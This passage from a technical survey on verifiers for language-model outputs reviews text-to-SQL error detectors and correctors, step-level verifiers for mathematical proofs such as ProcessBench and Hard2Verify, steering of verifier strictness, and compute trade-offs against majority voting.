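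On both SQL datasets, all three methods needed a τ of about 0.8 to beat greedy decoding. Tree search was the worst of the three up to that point, then improved sharply and overtook the others at 0.9. Iterative correction was usually no better than reranking until τ reached 1.0. Chen and colleagues conclude that tree search and iterative correction both need at least 90% accuracy, but their results suggest that iterative correction needs more than that.

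They then fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B as a real verifier. Its accuracy was 69.7% on Spider and 62.1% on BIRD. It did much better, at 88.5% and 85.1%, when it could also read the execution result and the program gave a score of zero to any query that failed to run. The percentages of questions answered correctly were:

| Verifier | Spider: rerank | Spider: correct | Spider: tree search | BIRD: rerank | BIRD: correct | BIRD: tree search |
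|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 62.3 | – | – | 16.0 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned, no execution | 61.5 | 51.7 | 56.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuned, with execution | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| Simulated, τ = 1.0 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |

Without execution results, iterative correction lowered the generator's score on Spider by more than ten points. With execution results, every method beat greedy decoding, but neither iterative correction nor tree search was significantly better than reranking. Iterative correction led on BIRD by eight questions. Tree search took 266 seconds per BIRD question, compared with 85 for iterative correction and 16 for reranking.

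#### Two meanings of accuracy

The fine-tuned verifier's pairwise accuracy, 69.7% or 88.5%, is how often the correct query scores higher when paired with a wrong query for the same question. The 90% threshold is for the simulation's τ, the chance that a single score is left intact, so the verifier's accuracy can't be compared directly with it.

A simulated verifier at the threshold (τ = 0.9) has a pairwise accuracy between 81% and 90%. When the correct query has s = 1 and the wrong one has s = 0, the verifier scores the correct query higher only if it leaves both scores unchanged, which happens with probability τ², or 81%. When the wrong query's result partly overlaps the reference, the correct query scores higher whenever its own score is unchanged, which happens with probability τ, or 90%.

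The fine-tuned verifier with execution results falls within this range on both datasets, so by that measure it arguably reached the threshold, yet tree search still did worse than reranking. The most likely reason is that the simulated errors were random, while a trained verifier's errors cluster. With random inversions, a verifier may overrate one wrong query but correctly reject a similar one. A trained verifier that misinterprets a question will probably overrate many similar wrong queries, and a longer search produces more of them.

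Easy pairs also raise the average. When Chen and colleagues scored queries that failed to run as zero, the original CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on BIRD rose by 29.4 points. At least 29.4% of the pairs must therefore have included a query that didn't run. The fine-tuned verifier with execution results gets all of those right automatically, so its accuracy on the remaining pairs was at most 79%.

The failures on Spider fit this explanation. In 37 cases, reranking returned a correct query and iterative correction did not. Verifier errors caused 29 of these failures. In 15 of those 29, the generator had already found a correct query, but an incorrect query from a later round scored higher and replaced it. The prompt probably contributed, because it described the query as "buggy" and asked for a fix even when the query was correct.

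The 90% figure is best read as a warning from one experiment, in which the generator alone got 16% of the BIRD questions right. A verifier with 90% accuracy won't necessarily make tree search or iterative correction worthwhile.

### Trained error detectors

*Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from an overlapping team at Ohio State University, describes a detector trained to find queries that run but are wrong. The detector takes only the question and the query as input, because adding the names of the database's tables and columns made it worse in early tests. Without those names, it has little chance of detecting that the generator picked the wrong column.

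The detector was trained on real errors. The researchers divided Spider's training databases into two halves, trained a generator on each half and collected its output on the other. The generator was therefore working with unfamiliar databases, as it would in use. They repeated this for three generators and tested the detectors on Spider's development set:

| Generator | Wrong queries caught | Correct queries rejected | Accuracy without detector | After reranking everything | After reranking only flagged questions |
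|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmBoP | 44% | 9% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| RESDSQL | 37% | 6% | 77.9% | 75.7% | 77.8% |
| NatSQL | 68% | 13% | 71.3% | 72.5% | 73.9% |

The detector judged queries correctly 80–82% of the time, compared with roughly 71–78% for accepting every query. Ranking queries by its score alone worsened results for two of the three generators. Keeping a query unless the detector flagged it reduced the damage. Ni and colleagues' verifier improved Spider results for every generator they tested, probably because it could read execution results and the score still included the generator's probability.

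A detector like this may be more useful for deciding when to ask a person. If users could fix every flagged query, reaching 95% accuracy with RESDSQL would take 382 interactions using the detector and 465 using the generator's own uncertainty.

The source of the errors also mattered. When the researchers trained the detector on errors NatSQL made on its own training questions, the detector's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.0%, and reranking no longer helped. In their study of translation into logic, Thatikonda and colleagues also collected real errors from passages the model had been trained on, which may have made those errors less useful for training.

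Larger models can detect more errors without special training, but they also raise more false alarms. *NL2SQL-BUGs* contains 1,019 correct and 999 wrong queries, labelled by experts. Six prompted models judged them with an average accuracy of 75.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 76.8%, but they made very different mistakes:

| | Wrong queries caught | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
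| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.3% | 13.8% |

At these rates, if a generator were right 90% of the time, GPT-4o would catch 85 of the 100 errors in every 1,000 queries and raise 284 false alarms. Gemini would catch 67 and raise 125. Neither would be safe to connect to an automatic corrector that often damaged correct queries. Both models are also well behind current ones, so these rates are weak evidence of what a prompted model could do now.

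All six models were bad at naming subtle errors. None identified a wrong join type as the problem, and the best result for errors with DISTINCT, the keyword that removes duplicates, was 6.8%.

### Trained correctors

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-SQL Error Correction with Language Models of Code*, trained CodeT5, a small programming model, to repair queries one clause at a time. They collected real errors by training a generator on four fifths of the Spider databases and running it on the rest. The corrector represents a query as a Python dictionary and writes its repair as a short program. For a request to list tweets by date, where the generator had sorted them by their text, the repair was:

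sql["orderBy"] = "order by tweets.createdate"

This format suits a model that has seen far more Python than SQL. Depending on the generator, the corrector added 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points to the share of queries that matched the reference clause by clause. It fixed 18 to 21 of the 100 errors sampled from each of three generators. It was better at fixing wrong names and values than wrong structure, which often takes several edits to repair. With SmBoP, the strongest of the three generators, it fixed 16 of 54 name and value errors and 3 of 26 structural errors.

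These results don't measure the main risk, because the corrector received only queries already known to be wrong. *SQLens* (2025) also defines correction as a task that starts from an incorrect query. In practice, a system must first decide which queries to send to the corrector.

The researchers suggest pairing the corrector with their detector. By a rough calculation for SmBoP, about 25 of every 100 queries are wrong, and the detector flags 11 of these along with 7 correct ones. If the corrector fixes a fifth of the flagged errors, it gains about 2 correct queries. Breaking about 2 of the 7 correct ones would cancel that gain, and the corrector was not trained to leave correct queries alone.

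#### Repairs and breakages

In *MIRA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off for several correctors. Three generators produced 1,785 queries for questions from BIRD and ScienceBenchmark, a set of scientific databases. Each corrector received all 655 wrong queries and all 1,130 correct ones, without labels showing which were which.

Two of the four correctors in the table have trained components. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes SHARE as three small models used in sequence. The first turns the query into a list of actions, the second repairs references to tables and columns, and the third repairs the logic before the system writes the final SQL. SQLFixAgent combines a fine-tuned model with retrieved examples of earlier repairs. The other two correctors prompt a general model, GPT-5. MAGIC gives it guidelines drawn from past mistakes, and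 MIRA gives it individual repairs from earlier corrections on the same database.

| Corrector | Wrong queries repaired | Correct queries broken | Accuracy (63.3% before) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARE | 228 (34.8%) | 117 (10.4%) | 69.5% | 23% |
| SQLFixAgent | 114 (17.4%) | 62 (5.5%) | 66.2% | 24% |
| MAGIC | 247 (37.7%) | 80 (7.1%) | 72.7% | 16% |
| MIRA | 261 (39.8%) | 18 (1.6%) | 76.9% | 4% |

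The last column applies the earlier break-even condition to these counts, assuming each corrector's two rates stay the same. All four correctors helped here because more than a third of the queries were wrong.

But these rates vary between sets of databases. On BIRD, SHARE raised even the best generator's accuracy from 80.1% to 83.0%. On ScienceBenchmark, about half the queries were wrong, which left far more to repair, yet SHARE lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points and SQLFixAgent lowered it by 1.3. Both untrained correctors raised it. The trained models had probably learned repairs that didn't suit these databases. A corrector's results on one set of databases are therefore a poor guide to whether it will lower accuracy on another.

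MIRA had an advantage in this comparison because it could use confirmed corrections for a quarter of the questions about each database, and SHARE is not designed to use such a record. However, an ablation shows that MIRA's low breakage is partly due to a check it makes before applying a remembered repair. It examines the question, the query and the database for signs of the same error, and keeps the original query if it finds none. On 371 BIRD questions, replacing this check with a judgement of similarity reduced repairs only from 42 to 40 but raised breakages from 3 to 14.

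### Scoring the steps of a query

These detectors and correctors all judge finished queries. *Reward-SQL*, whose generator builds a query from subqueries, comes closer to checking during generation. In one of its examples, the task is to find the five cricketers with the most runs per match. An ordinary generator joined an extra table, which duplicated rows and inflated the run totals. The final query ran normally, but running each subquery separately can expose the duplication before later subqueries use the result.

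The system trains a process reward model on rollout labels from a tree search and uses its scores both to train the generator and to choose among finished samples. It reached 70.3% on BIRD, compared with 63.0% for a generator rewarded only for final answers. The 7.3-point difference reflects the new query format, the step rewards and the sample selection together, so not all of it can be attributed to the verifier.

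Ban and colleagues use a closely related verifier that scores each clause. To train the generator, they add up the verifier's raw clause scores instead of multiplying probabilities. Both systems use the verifier mainly to train the generator or choose among its outputs, and neither lets the verifier rewrite a clause, so they provide little evidence about correction during generation.

### When the reference query is wrong

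Nearly all these results depend on reference queries, some of which are wrong. One Spider question asks for the different addresses where students live, but its reference query returns the *number* of addresses. Scoring against that query would mark a verifier right for accepting it and a generator wrong for listing the addresses. Liu, Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o to flag suspect queries and people to confirm the errors, and found 16 faulty queries in Spider's development set (1.6%) and 106 in BIRD's (6.9%).

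In a more thorough audit, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found far more errors, affecting 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a 498-question subset of BIRD. The rate was 62.8% for the 121 examples they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. These figures include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. In one BIRD example, the annotator mistook "K-12" for grades 1 to 12, so the count wrongly included kindergarten pupils.

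Jin and colleagues then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 text-to-SQL systems. On average, 16.4 verdicts per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking.

If about 24 in 100 verdicts change, a perfect verifier would agree with the original labels only about 76% of the time. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because some corrections reworded the question and the systems then wrote different queries. A verifier that scores 80% on BIRD could therefore be very good, or it could have learned the annotators' habits. For example, a missing DISTINCT keyword was a common fault in the reference queries, and a verifier trained on those labels would learn to accept that omission.

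A wrong query can also return the right answer. For six of the 100 questions, Jin and colleagues had to change the database before a wrong query would return a wrong answer. One such query looked for the slowest lap in a race but sorted the times as text, which places "11:00" below "2:05". No lap in the original data was long enough to expose the mistake, so they added an eleven-minute lap.

Spider also has scoring problems. The error-detection team found that if a reference query returned nothing, the official script accepted any other query that returned nothing. Fixing this and three other faults changed the verdicts on 3.3–4% of examples, but it changed each generator's overall accuracy by less than one point because the mistakes largely cancelled out. They don't cancel out for a verifier, because it learns from individual labels. *MIRA*'s counts of repairs and breakages are more trustworthy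 in this respect, at least for BIRD, because they come from a corrected version of the Mini-Dev questions.

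## How well verifiers find errors in mathematical reasoning

In mathematics, researchers have directly measured how well verifiers judge single steps, whereas most of the evidence from logic and SQL is indirect because it comes from final results. The researchers give a verifier a problem and a finished solution, and it has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. A program then compares its answer with experts' labels.

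Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give an example where the problem is to find the angle between 0° and 180° that has the same cosine as 568°. The generator correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, and gets 28° instead of 152°. The false rule appears in the third step, so a verifier gets credit only if it identifies that step as the error.

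### ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

ProcessBench has become the usual test for step verifiers. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, built a smaller and much harder one from the work of stronger generators:

| | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,400 solutions | 200 solutions with 1,860 steps |
| Problems | School to olympiad level, mostly with a single final answer | 80 recent olympiad problems, mostly open-ended |
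| Generators | 12 Qwen and Llama models | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| What the experts marked | The first error | Every step |
| A later step that builds on an error | Not marked | Wrong |

For ProcessBench, three experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. The experts were given reference solutions because they had hesitated over the harder problems without them. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Scores on the test are probably slightly higher as a result, because the discarded solutions were the ones people found hardest to judge.

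Hard2Verify took over 500 hours of expert work, including three rounds of review. It uses the olympiad grading standard, which counts a true claim without sufficient justification as an error. The models that generated the solutions often failed to meet this standard. For example, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Both tests use the F1 score mentioned earlier. If a is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and b the share of flawed solutions in which it names the exact first error, the score is:

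F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that accepts every solution is right about all the correct ones but locates no errors, so the harmonic mean of its two accuracies is zero. One that accepts 95% of correct solutions and locates 30% of first errors scores 46, well below the ordinary average of 62.5.

### Current scores

When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, the Math-Shepherd verifier scored 31.5, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model not specially trained for the task, scored 87.9. Trained verifiers then improved quickly, and in 2025 the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 78.3. Progress has since been slower. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still ranked a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model best overall in its comparison. The paper's method beat an ordinary process reward model with the same setup by 9.2%.

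Hard2Verify gives a very different picture of the same models. The two rates in this table follow from the averages that Pandit and colleagues published, except for FARE-20B, a verifier that writes out its checks. Its figures come from Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*:

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
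| GPT-5 | 79% | 63% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79% | 49% | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 53% | 52.5 |
| FARE-20B (trained verifier) | 76% | 28% | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81% | 26% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (trained verifier) | 56% | 28% | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 1% | 2.5 |

Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, but here it accepted almost every step. Among the general models that Pandit and colleagues prompted, weaker models caught fewer errors, and the weakest marked nearly every step as correct. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as a general identity, and a 36-billion-parameter verifier accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

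The trained process reward model accepted about 90% of correct steps but rejected 44% of the correct solutions, because false alarms accumulate over a solution's roughly nine steps.

The process reward model is weak on these proofs but clearly better than chance. Pandit and colleagues describe scores like 37.3 as significantly worse than random guessing, but they assume that guessing would score 50, which is too high for this task. A guesser that accepted half of all solutions and otherwise picked one of about nine steps at random would locate only 5% of first errors and score about 10.

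Verifiers recognise that a solution is flawed much more reliably than they find the flaw. When GPT-5 judged every step in turn instead of naming the first error directly, it rejected 94% of the flawed solutions, but the first step it flagged was the actual first error in only 68%. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the figures were 78% and 28%. This gap matters more for correcting solutions than for discarding them, because correction requires identifying which step to rewrite.

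Longer reasoning helped the verifiers more than majority voting did. When gpt-oss-120B reasoned at length rather than briefly, its F1 for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. A smaller version gained almost nothing from a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these scores are not a good guide to the strongest general models of late 2026.

#### Generators stronger than the verifier

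Hard2Verify adds to the evidence that a stronger generator's errors are harder to catch. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged solutions written by all three models, and each caught the largest share of errors in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini both caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions. Gemini also accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's, so it was more lenient towards its own steps than towards GPT-5's, whether they were right or wrong.

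Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the generator. They had each model check its own solutions and, for every problem, compared the share of steps it wrote correctly with the share it judged accurately. The second share was nearly always higher. But a verifier that accepted every step would make the two shares equal, because it would be right about exactly the steps that were correct. The comparison therefore shows only that the models did better than a verifier that accepts everything. The table is better evidence, and in it the models that could catch errors in strong proofs were mostly strong models themselves.

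### Making a verifier stricter or more lenient

A verifier that writes out its checks can appear to reason about a step while only justifying a verdict it has already reached. Zhou and colleagues found such a case in Qwen3-8B. A solution had simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the verifier restated the calculation without redoing it. They suspected that the model decides whether to accept a step before it writes the paragraph about that step, so they looked for a trace of the decision in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer computes at each token.

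They took 500 flawed solutions and had the verifier check each one 16 times. They kept those that it accepted in at least one run and correctly rejected in another, so that the solution was the same and only the verdict differed. They then recorded the hidden state h at the blank line just before the paragraph about the wrong step, and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (average h before a correct rejection) − (average h before a miss)

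To make the verifier stricter, the program adds a multiple α of d to the hidden state at every blank line, then rescales the sum to the hidden state's original length. A second direction, built in the same way from correct solutions, makes the verifier more lenient. This method, called steering, does not change the model's weights.

On the MATH part of ProcessBench, steering the verifier in the strict direction reduced missed errors by up to 33.3%, and steering it in the lenient direction reduced false alarms by up to 56.5%. With strict steering, the verifier recalculated the bandage problem above and found x + 59. But steering every solution in the same direction reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of the model's 36 layers.

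To soften this trade-off, Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier that uses the verifier's hidden state to predict whether a solution is correct. Their method, VerifySteer, makes the verifier stricter with solutions predicted to be wrong and more lenient with those predicted to be right. It makes no change when the prediction is uncertain, and it skips blank lines where the hidden state already points in the right direction. VerifySteer raised Qwen3-8B's score on ProcessBench from 69.9 to 72.3. A vote over four separate checks scored about the same but took four times as much computing.

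The gain was largest for FARE-20B on Hard2Verify, where its F1 rose from 41.5 to 51.1. The share of first errors it located rose from 28% to 37%, and the share of correct solutions it accepted rose from 76% to 81%. These rates are consistent with a split of 42 correct and 158 flawed solutions, which would mean it located 14 more errors and accepted only two more correct solutions. Steering still left a trade-off for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, which located 21.5% of first errors, up from 18.0%, but accepted slightly fewer correct solutions.

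Training can also change how strict a verifier is. FARE-20B was trained from gpt-oss-20B, which, when it reasoned only briefly, located 19% of first errors and accepted 90% of correct solutions. After training, it located more first errors but accepted fewer correct solutions, as did the Lean critics described earlier. F1 weights the two rates equally, but false alarms matter more for a corrector attached to a good generator, so its developer might sensibly choose a more lenient setting with a lower F1.

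### How far to trust a score

A verifier's scores are calibrated if they match how often steps are actually correct, so that about 80% of the steps scored at 0.8 are correct. If the verifier learned from rollouts, its scores should instead match how often steps lead to the right answer. Calibration is a property of many scores, so a program can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular one. That score may reflect training on many similar steps, or it may be little more than a guess.

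Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a process reward model, BetaPRM, to predict both a step's score and how reliable that score is. They did so because rollout labels are noisy. If the true chance of success from a step is 0.5 and a program samples 16 continuations, the share that succeed will usually be between 0.38 and 0.63. Ordinary training treats that share as the exact target.

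BetaPRM instead predicts a range of plausible success rates for each step, in the form of a beta distribution. This has a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is high when the model is confident. The spread is:

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

The loss is −log of the probability that this prediction gives to the observed number of successes. Suppose that the model predicts 0.8. How well it does depends on its confidence and on what the 16 continuations show:

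| Prediction | Probability of 13 successes | Probability of 8 successes |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.8, completely certain | 25% | 0.6% |
| μ = 0.8, κ = 5 | 12% | 3.4% |

The loss rewards confidence when the count is close to the prediction and penalises it heavily when it isn't, so the model learns to be confident only where its predictions tend to be accurate. Another term in the loss penalises a high κ when μ and the observed share differ.

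The program chooses among finished solutions by averaging μ over each solution's steps and subtracting a penalty proportional to the share of steps whose σ exceeds a limit. If the penalty is 0.1 when every step is uncertain, a solution with an average of 0.82 and half its steps uncertain scores 0.77. The program would instead choose a solution that averages 0.78 with no uncertain steps.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with pictures, using it to choose among 16 solutions to each. Compared with an ordinary process reward model, it raised final-answer accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the underlying model. It was no better at finding wrong steps, with changes between −0.6 and +1.2 points. The test of finding wrong steps apparently compared only the mean with a threshold, so it does not show whether the spread could help find errors.

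The spread can also reduce computation. Li and colleagues' procedure samples solutions in small batches and stops when the top solution's pessimistic score is higher than every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, it takes another strong solution, cuts it at the first step with a low pessimistic score, and generates new continuations from there. If no step scores that low, it cuts at the most uncertain one. This used 17–34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions, and accuracy rose slightly on every dataset. Without the stopping rule, accuracy usually fell slightly, perhaps because the verifier overrated some of the extra solutions.

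### Where an error begins

A mistake in one step of a solution may not become visible until a later step. Suppose a class of 28 has two fifths as many boys as girls, so there are 8 boys. A generator writes "Boys make up two fifths of the class" and then "There are 2/5 × 28 = 11.2 boys." The first step misreads the problem but sounds plausible. The second step's arithmetic is right, but the result is impossible. A corrector that tried to repair only the second step might round 11.2 to 11.

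Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method, PRO, for tracing an error back to its source. It uses a prompted language model without extra training, in four stages:

1. Check whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and also whether it is a sound basis for the next step.
2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, break it and the next step into smaller pieces and check again.
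3. List up to five steps where the error might have begun, rewrite each in turn, and see whether the inconsistency disappears.
4. Have the model choose the most likely source.

On the school problems in ProcessBench, PRO did slightly better than a method that only checks forwards. It located 0 to 6 percentage points more of the first errors, depending on the model. Solutions to these problems average about five steps, so an error has few later steps to affect. Qwen2.5-72B gained the most, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 97% to 91%.

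Results were clearer on a synthetic arithmetic task of adjustable size. With Llama-3.3-70B, PRO scored 98.4 on the smallest size, while forward checking scored 99.4. On the largest, PRO scored 56.5 and forward checking scored 46.6. PRO's advantage grew with the length of the reasoning, as expected if errors are hard to locate because their symptoms appear far from their causes.

This complicates online correction, because the next step has not been generated yet. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that no rule based only on forward checks can always detect the point where a solution stops being coherent. One remedy is to go back past the latest step, as STRIDE and VGB do.

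### Right answers from wrong steps

Some solutions reach the right answer despite a wrong step. In ProcessBench, the share of correct-answer solutions with at least one wrong step was 3.5% on school problems, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The solutions came from models from 2024 and earlier, but the trend may help explain why rollout labels are less accurate on harder problems.

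In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also looked for correct answers with flawed derivations, in university-level science and engineering. They found them in about 17% of the responses they collected. In their example, a solver finds the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for its circumference, 2πr, and gets the correct answer, 4π, by coincidence.

One test contains 2,530 responses, each labeled for whether the answer and the whole derivation are correct. When the answer was right but the derivation was flawed, four trained verifiers detected the flaw only 5–12% of the time. General-purpose models detected it more often, from 22% for Qwen3-4B to 46% for GPT-OSS-120B.

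The trained verifiers were at a disadvantage in this comparison because their developers had built them mainly to compare final answers with a reference. They are what this report calls outcome verifiers, so their failure is weak evidence of how verifiers trained on steps would perform. GPT-OSS-120B was at a disadvantage too, because Wang, Guo and colleagues kept only responses on which its verdicts had varied across eight attempts. Its 46% is therefore probably lower than it would be on a random sample of such flaws.

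### Marking steps and choosing answers

Zhang and colleagues compared training labels and found that the verifier that was best at marking steps was the worst at choosing answers. In the *SAPO* experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the two skills diverged over several rounds of training.

The underlying model had only 0.5 billion parameters. Step accuracy, measured against first-error labels from GPT-4o, rose steadily for all the process reward models tested. But when the same reward models chose among at least 50 solutions per problem, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell after several rounds.

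Flawed solutions with right answers probably explain little of this, since they are rare on school problems. A more likely reason is that step accuracy is an average over ordinary steps, while the choice among 50 solutions depends on the few that the verifier overrates. Chen and colleagues conclude that best-of-n results do not reliably measure the quality of a process reward model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* recommends reporting both a step-level score and final-answer accuracy.

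Even the step-level score imperfectly predicts how well a verifier will perform during generation. The score is measured on finished solutions, whereas a verifier used during generation checks partial solutions that its own earlier decisions have shaped.

### Other subjects

*PRIME* also shows how verdicts on whole derivations vary by subject. The verifiers received the reference answer, so the table includes a program that only compares answers:

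| Share of verdicts that were right | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program comparing answers | 63.7% | 65.9% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 67.3% | 77.5% | 73.7% | 81.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3% | 82.4% | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 86.7% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 88.2% |

All of them did worst in mathematics. The program's own scores suggest that biology was easier partly because the answer alone settled more cases. The trained verifier beat the program by only 3.6 points in mathematics, but by 8 to 12 points in the other subjects.

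The ability to find the exact faulty step may transfer less well from mathematics to medicine. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested PRO and simpler methods on 450 medical arguments, some with artificial errors. When Qwen2.5-72B read a whole argument in one pass, it located 27% of the errors, compared with 66% on school mathematics. Llama-3.3-70B located 12%, compared with 69%. With all four models, PRO found more errors than forward checking but also raised more false alarms. It increased the share of errors Qwen2.5-72B found from 29% to 38%, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 it accepted fewer than half of the correct arguments. The medical errors may have been so hard to locate because a medical statement can be true in itself and still belong to a mistaken diagnosis.

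Researchers have begun to test verifiers on code and on agents (language models that act over many steps). In the *SAPO* experiments, the verifier's step accuracy on short Python programs improved over the training rounds, as it had in mathematics. *GPRM* (2026), a paper on a process reward model, includes a test in which the verifier must find the earliest critical error in an agent's attempt at a household task, an online purchase or a research question. In a harder version, the verifier must also identify which part of the agent caused the error.

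## Trained verifiers compared with simpler checks

A trained verifier requires computing power for training and again each time it checks a solution. A developer could instead use that computing power to generate more samples. The developer could also prompt the generator to recheck its work, train it to correct itself, or use an ordinary program to check the parts that can be checked automatically.

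### Voting on the same budget

Self-consistency, the majority vote over several sampled solutions, needs no verifier at all. Researchers often compare the two at the same number of solutions, which leaves out the cost of verification. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted it. Their verifier was a fine-tuned copy of the generator that wrote a critique before each verdict. They allowed each critique twice the length of a solution, so S solutions with V critiques each cost, in units of one solution:

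C = S × (1 + 2V)

With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH problems and 32 critiques per solution, the verifier matched self-consistency using a quarter as many solutions. But each solution took 65 units of compute instead of one, so the verifier used about 16 times as much compute overall. Singhi and colleagues also tried fewer critiques per solution, and estimated that the verifier needs eight times the compute of self-consistency to match it.

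Above that point, the verifier does outperform voting. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and the verifier eventually beat voting's best result by 3.8%, using 128 times as much computing. The gain was largest on the hardest problems. Fine-tuning the verifier also helped. When Singhi and colleagues only prompted the same model to verify, it needed far more computing to reach the same accuracy.

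Nearly all of that extra computation comes from writing critiques. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a small scorer, with 1.5 billion parameters, that outputs only a score. It reads each finished solution once, without the long reasoning that came before it. It learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones by minimising −log σ(r₁ − r₂) for every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, where r₁ is the correct solution's score, r₂ is the incorrect one's, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

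Scoring 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter generator added 2% to the computing needed to write them. One written critique of each solution, from a trained verifier of the generator's size, would have added about 155%. Accuracy with 32 solutions per problem was:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
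| Self-consistency | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest-scoring solution | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Average score with a penalty for few votes | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

(AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.)

By itself, the scorer did worse than a vote on three of the four test sets. Combined with a vote, it did better on all four. The method in the last row averages the scores of all solutions that share an answer, then subtracts:

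0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

Here N is the number of solutions and n is the number that gave this answer. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times. If scores run from 0 to 1, a lone solution scored 0.95 drops to 0.08, well below a common answer averaging 0.6. The penalty protects against the overrated outliers that make best-of-n worse as the number of solutions grows.

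The gains over self-consistency are small, between 0.5 and 2.5 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 2.5 points there is less than one problem. But there were gains on every test set, and 2% more compute would not have been enough to generate even one extra sample. Written critiques outperformed the scorer on AIME 2025 only when the compute budget was large enough for about 35 solutions.

A verifier can also save computation by ending the search early. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a trained 8-billion-parameter verifier scores two candidate answers, and the generator writes more only if the verifier rejects both. With Qwen3-32B as the generator, this method reached 77% on AIME 2025 with 75% of the tokens that self-consistency used. The saving would be smaller if that count excludes the verifier's own tokens.

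All these verifiers judged finished solutions. VGSC, which intervenes during generation, needed far more computation than self-consistency to achieve its gains. However, Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that with a very light verifier, the computation VGSC saves by generating fewer tokens can exceed what its second scoring model adds.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with a system that checks every step. A language model rewrites the generator's solution as a chain of small steps, each with a stated justification, and other models judge the steps. After a limited number of repairs, the system either certifies the answer or gives none. The judges are prompted models without special training, so a trained verifier might do better.

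On 100 GPQA questions, run three times, the generator's first answer was right 56.3% of the time. The system certified answers in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those were right. It wrote as many tokens per question as eight ordinary solutions, so Gupta and colleagues gave self-consistency eight samples to match and let it answer only when enough of them agreed. It also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so it doesn't show that either method is better. The comparison counts only the tokens that the models wrote. If it also counted the tokens they read, self-consistency could have had 19 samples.

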